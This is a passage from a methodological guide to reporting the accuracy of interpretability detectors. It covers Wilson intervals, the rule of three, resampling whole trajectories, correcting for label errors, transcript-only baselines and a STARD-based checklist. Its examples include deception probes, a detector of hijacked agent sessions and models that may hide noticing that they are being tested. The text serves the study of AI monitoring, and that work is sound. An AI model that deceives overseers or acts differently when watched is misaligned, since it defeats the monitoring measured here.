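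Bian and colleagues also use coarse thresholds, from 10% to 100% of the heads in steps of 10%. The smallest circuit has about 14 heads, so even a perfect ranking would have a recall of only 54% on names. The next circuit, with about 29 heads, would include at least three false positives. The curve has no point at 26 heads, the only size at which a perfect method could match the reference circuit exactly.

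## Few positives, imperfect labels and what a report should state

Four of the 37 features that Stecher and colleagues' detector ranked highest became carriers, a precision of 10.8%. One more carrier would have made it 13.5%, and one fewer 8.1%. With counts this small, chance has a large effect on every measure.

### Intervals for small counts

A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are compatible with an observed count. The Wilson interval includes every candidate rate for which the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors, and such a range contains the true rate in about 95% of samples. If *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of units and *z* is 1.96, the two ends of the interval are

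(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

| Result | Observed share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 37 flagged features are carriers | 10.8% | 4.3% to 24.7% |
| 17 of 370 flagged features are carriers | 4.6% | 2.9% to 7.2% |
| 17 of 37 carriers found | 45.9% | 31% to 62% |
| 4 of 5 positives found | 80% | 38% to 96% |
| 40 of 50 positives found | 80% | 67% to 89% |

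The low end for the 37 flagged features, 4.3%, is well above the base rate of 1.2%, so the detector almost certainly does better than picking features at random. Its lift, however, could be anywhere from about 4 to 21.

The simpler formula in many textbooks, *p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), doesn't work for very small samples. If a detector finds 4 of 5 positives, the formula gives a 95% confidence interval for recall of 45% to 115%.

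Only positives count towards the sample size for recall. A test with 5 positives and 10,000 negatives measures specificity very precisely but leaves recall almost unknown, which is easy to miss because the total is so large.

### When there are no false positives

A detector that flags none of *n* negatives has an observed false positive rate (FPR) of zero, but its true FPR may be higher. The chance of no false positives among *n* independent negatives is (1 − FPR)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when the FPR is about 3/*n*, so the FPR is at most about 3/*n* with 95% confidence.

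This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30, and warns that seeing no cases of a side effect doesn't show that a treatment never causes it.

To show that the FPR is below 0.1%, a team needs about 3,000 negatives and no false positives. With one false positive, it needs about 4,700 negatives, and with two, about 6,300.

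The text-reading detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested flagged none of the 825 negatives and found 76.3% of the hijacked sessions, so its precision was 100%. By the rule of three, its false positive rate could be as high as 0.36%. At that rate, precision would be 81% if 2% of sessions were hijacked, and 17% if 0.1% were. These limits apply only to sessions written from the benchmark's templates.

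The rule also applies to recall. To show that recall is above 90%, a team needs about 30 positives and no misses. If it has 5 positives and finds them all, it can show only that recall is above about 55%.

### Related units

Both the Wilson interval and the rule of three assume independent units. Suppose a deception probe flags 80 of 100 positive turns drawn from ten trajectories. If the turns were independent, the interval for recall would be 71% to 87%. But if the probe flags either every turn in a trajectory or none, its recall is effectively 8 out of 10, and the interval is 49% to 94%.

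The usual remedy is to resample whole trajectories. The team draws ten trajectories at random, allowing repeats, keeps all the turns from each one, and calculates recall. It repeats this several thousand times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. If turns within a trajectory tend to get the same verdict, this range will be wider than one from resampling single turns. With only ten trajectories, the range is still rough.

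Which group to resample depends on the claim. Li and colleagues trained 15 models for each of 18 combinations of depth, width and weight decay, using five sets of starting weights and three orderings of the training data. Someone who wants to predict new training runs with the same settings can resample runs within each combination. To predict models with other settings, they should resample whole combinations, which leaves 18 groups instead of 270 models.

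Conmy and colleagues checked every edge in the network, so the result for ACDC's 68 edges has no sampling error as a description of that network on that task. It is exact if the reference circuit is right. But it is only one observation of how ACDC would perform on a new task, however many thousands of edges the network has.

### Few positives for training and few for testing

Researchers who monitor models for rare misbehaviour may have only a handful of positives for training and testing. Tyagi and Heimersheim studied the training problem using Gemma 2 9B probes that detect spam emails and Llama 3.3 70B probes that detect dishonest answers in MASK, a benchmark that asks a model a neutral question and then pressures it to give a false answer. They compared training on equal numbers of positives and negatives with training on the same positives and many more negatives (1,750 for spam and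 340 for honesty).

The table shows how much the extra negatives helped, averaged over the five best probes.

| Task | Positives in training | Change in AUROC | Change in recall at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 1 to 10 | +0.045 | +9.3 points |
| Spam | 50 to 150 | 0.000 | +1.5 points |
| Honesty | 1 to 10 | +0.055 | +3.4 points |
| Honesty | 50 to 150 | +0.007 | +4.1 points |

Extra negatives clearly help when positives are scarce, at least on data like the training data. When the spam probes trained on 1 to 10 positives were tested on text messages instead of emails, the extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered recall by 3.1 points.

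Tyagi and Heimersheim also used GPT-4o-mini to write more spam emails based on the real ones. Doubling the number of positives this way raised recall by about 10 points for the best probes, roughly as much as doubling the number of real examples. Multiplying the positives by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, possibly because they began to learn the style of the generated emails. Larger models also tended to need fewer positives.

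These results are encouraging, but positives were scarce only in training. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested every probe on a separate set that was half positive, and they don't state its size. A team with five known cases of misalignment could train a probe this way but would have no positives left to test it or to tell which five probe designs were best.

Cross-validation would let the team test on each of the five units in turn, but the estimate of recall would still come from only five units, however well the detector was trained. If it found four of them, the range for recall would be 38% to 96%.

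### Errors in the labels

A larger sample doesn't correct wrong labels. Suppose a perfect detector flags exactly the 100 positives among 10,000 units. The reference labels are correct for 80% of the positives, but they also label 1% of the 9,900 negatives, or 99 units, as positive.

| | Labelled positive | Labelled negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
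| Total | 179 | 9,821 | 10,000 |

The detector made no mistakes, but its apparent precision is 80% and its apparent recall is 80/179 = 45%. Recall falls further because positives are so rare that mislabelling 1% of the negatives produces more incorrect positive labels than correct ones.

Epidemiologists have a correction for this, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade answers in place of people. If the labels have a known sensitivity and specificity, then

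apparent share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity),

and solving for the true share gives

true share = (apparent share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, the labels have a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99, so the denominator is 0.79. The labels mark 1.79% of all units as positive, so the corrected base rate is (0.0179 − 0.01) / 0.79 = 1%. They mark 80% of the flagged units as positive, so the corrected precision is (0.80 − 0.01) / 0.79 = 100%. The detector flags 1% of all units, and these are all the positives there are, so its corrected recall is also 100%.

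This correction assumes conditional independence, meaning that the labels are wrong equally often on flagged and unflagged units of the same class. In *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021) used simulations to compare two other corrections, by Staquet and by Brenner, which also require the reference standard's error rates.

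The assumption can easily fail in interpretability research. If a language model labels transcripts as deceptive because of certain words, and a probe responds to the same words, the model and the probe will make the same mistakes. Suppose another detector flags 80 real positives and 20 negatives that the labels wrongly mark as positive. Its apparent precision is 100%, its true precision is 80%, and the formula gives (1 − 0.01) / 0.79 = 125%. A researcher can tell that 125% is wrong because precision can't exceed 100%, but fewer shared mistakes would inflate precision without producing an impossible value.

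The correction also requires accurate error rates for the labels. In the example with the perfect detector, the labels wrongly mark 1% of negatives as positive. A researcher who assumed 0.5% would get a corrected recall of 62%, and one who assumed 1.5% would get 271%. Researchers have to measure the rate by checking a sample of the labels by hand. If they find 2 errors among 200 negatives, the Wilson interval runs from 0.3% to 3.6%, which is far too wide for the correction to be useful when only 1% of units are positive.

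Lee and colleagues show that the corrected estimate, unlike some other methods, stays unbiased when the test data differ from the data used to measure the labels' error rates. This can hold only if the error rates are the same on both datasets, because the formula uses them directly. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against measuring the error rates once and reusing them for other models. The formula divides any mismatch in these rates by Youden's J for the labels. Dividing by a J of 0.79 makes little difference, but dividing by a J of 0.2 multiplies the mismatch by five.

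Correcting the metrics for label errors is most useful when positives are common and the labels are fairly good. If the labels are poor, relabelling the flagged units and a random sample of the unflagged ones is often a better use of time.

### Comparison with detectors that don't read internals

A probe can detect deception accurately and still add nothing to what a careful reader would learn from the transcript. To show that using a model's internals improves detection, researchers need to compare the probe with a detector that doesn't use them.

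A similar comparison shows whether a complicated detector is better than a simple one. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses six statistics from a single training run to predict which SAE features will reappear in runs with other random seeds. The detector's AUROC is 0.869 in the main setting. Together, the six statistics improve on the AUROC of activation frequency alone by at least 0.265, so activation frequency doesn't explain most of the detector's success.

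Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, made the comparison for three tools that read activations, and the result was less favourable. They built an automated pipeline called CHIVE, which finds odd behaviour in a language model and tests what causes it by editing the prompt. For example, Gemma 3 27B incorrectly described the output range of a short function in 26 of 30 responses. When CHIVE renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30.

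Each unit in the evaluation is a claim that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs. Karvonen and colleagues labelled a claim true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if it had changed it by 15 or less, and left out the cases in between. A second language model then estimated the probability that each claim was true. It received the transcript alone or the transcript and up to five calls to one tool:

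- an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations,
- a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words, or
- an SAE, with a written description of each active feature.

The table gives the AUROC on 1,294 claims about Gemma for three language models in the role of predictor.

| Information available | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
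|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With SAE | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool improved on the transcript for any predictor, and the result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B. Without the first row, the AUROC of 0.812 with the SAE would look like good evidence that SAE features help explain behaviour.

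Precision would have been even more misleading. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus 4.8 answered more often that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. Of the 1,294 claims, 682 were true, so its precision rose from about 76% to 79%. Someone who compared only precision would conclude that the tool helped, although balanced accuracy fell from 73.5% to 72%.

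The tool's output contained some information about whether claims were true. On a subset of 952 claims, a language model found at least one supporting clue in the autoencoder's descriptions for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. The frequency of such clues predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.60. The transcript alone gave 0.77, and adding the clues raised this by only 0.001, so nearly everything useful in them was already in the transcript.

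Karvonen and colleagues made a similar comparison for models that predict their own behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about Qwen3-8B. If a model could draw on private knowledge of its internal state, Qwen3-8B should have been better than Llama at predicting Qwen3-8B's behaviour, but it wasn't. The reverse experiment, with Llama as the target, gave the same result.

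CHIVE tests only some of what these tools might do. Similar tools have helped researchers find hidden behaviours that other researchers had deliberately trained into a model, because the behaviour often appears in the activations as a concept missing from the prompt. In CHIVE, the cause is usually a visible feature of the prompt. One of the researchers argues in a comment below their post *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* that the tools are more promising where behaviour alone can't settle the question, such as when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't mention it.

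This is a fair point, but it makes the comparison more important, because nobody can check the tool's answer directly in those cases. The post says that most case studies in system cards, the safety documents that AI companies publish with new models, don't include a comparison with someone who reads only the transcript. Readers therefore can't tell how much the tools contributed.

A single investigation can produce up to four claims about the same behaviour, so any confidence interval for these results should come from resampling whole investigations.

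### A reporting list

Medicine has had a standard for reporting the accuracy of diagnostic tests since 2003. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) revised it into a list of 30 items. The next table gives a shorter list for detectors of model mechanisms, with the closest STARD items.

| What to report | Reason | STARD 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| The four counts | Readers can calculate any measure at that threshold. | Item 23 |
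| How the researchers sampled positives and negatives | Easy cases raise recall and specificity. | Items 6–9 and 21 |
| The base rate in the test and in the intended use | Precision from one doesn't apply to the other. | Item 3 covers intended use, but not its base rate |
| The threshold and how the researchers chose it | A threshold chosen on the test data makes the results look too good. | Item 12a |
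| Recall and specificity, with intervals | A recall of 80% could come from 5 positives or 5,000. | Item 24 |
| The ROC curve and AUROC | Readers with different error costs may need another threshold. | Optional |
| Precision recalculated at the intended base rates | Users need to know how many flags will be false. | None |
| Results for baselines | The internals may add nothing to the transcript. | None |

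The two lists agree on most of what is needed to judge a test result. Bossuyt and colleagues also reject the idea that sensitivity and specificity are fixed properties of a test, which is why they ask for so much detail about the patients. They don't require a comparison with simpler tests, but they note that the gain in accuracy from combining tests can be more informative than the accuracy of a single test.

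STARD is stricter about the labels. Under STARD, researchers should describe the reference standard in enough detail for others to repeat it, explain why they chose it, and state whether the people who applied it knew the test's result. Interpretability researchers should adopt all three practices. The third matters because someone who knows that a probe flagged a transcript may be more willing to call it deceptive. STARD also covers how researchers handled missing and unclear results and how they decided on the sample size.

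Many of the remaining items, such as funding and registration, are common to medical research in general. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) is a newer version for medical AI. It adds or changes 18 items, including some on datasets and on how researchers evaluated the AI system.

A checklist has only a modest effect on its own. After the first version of the STARD checklist was published, studies reported an average of 1.4 more items. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* examined 74 studies of bedside ultrasound and found that they reported an average of 19.7 of the 30 items. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis* found that many tests of AI systems were published without enough figures to reconstruct the counts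 of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives.

Interpretability researchers can avoid much of this problem by publishing a file with each unit's score, label and group. Medical researchers often can't do this because of patient privacy, but privacy usually isn't an obstacle for circuit edges, SAE features or synthetic transcripts. Readers could then calculate the counts, the ROC curve and the intervals themselves.
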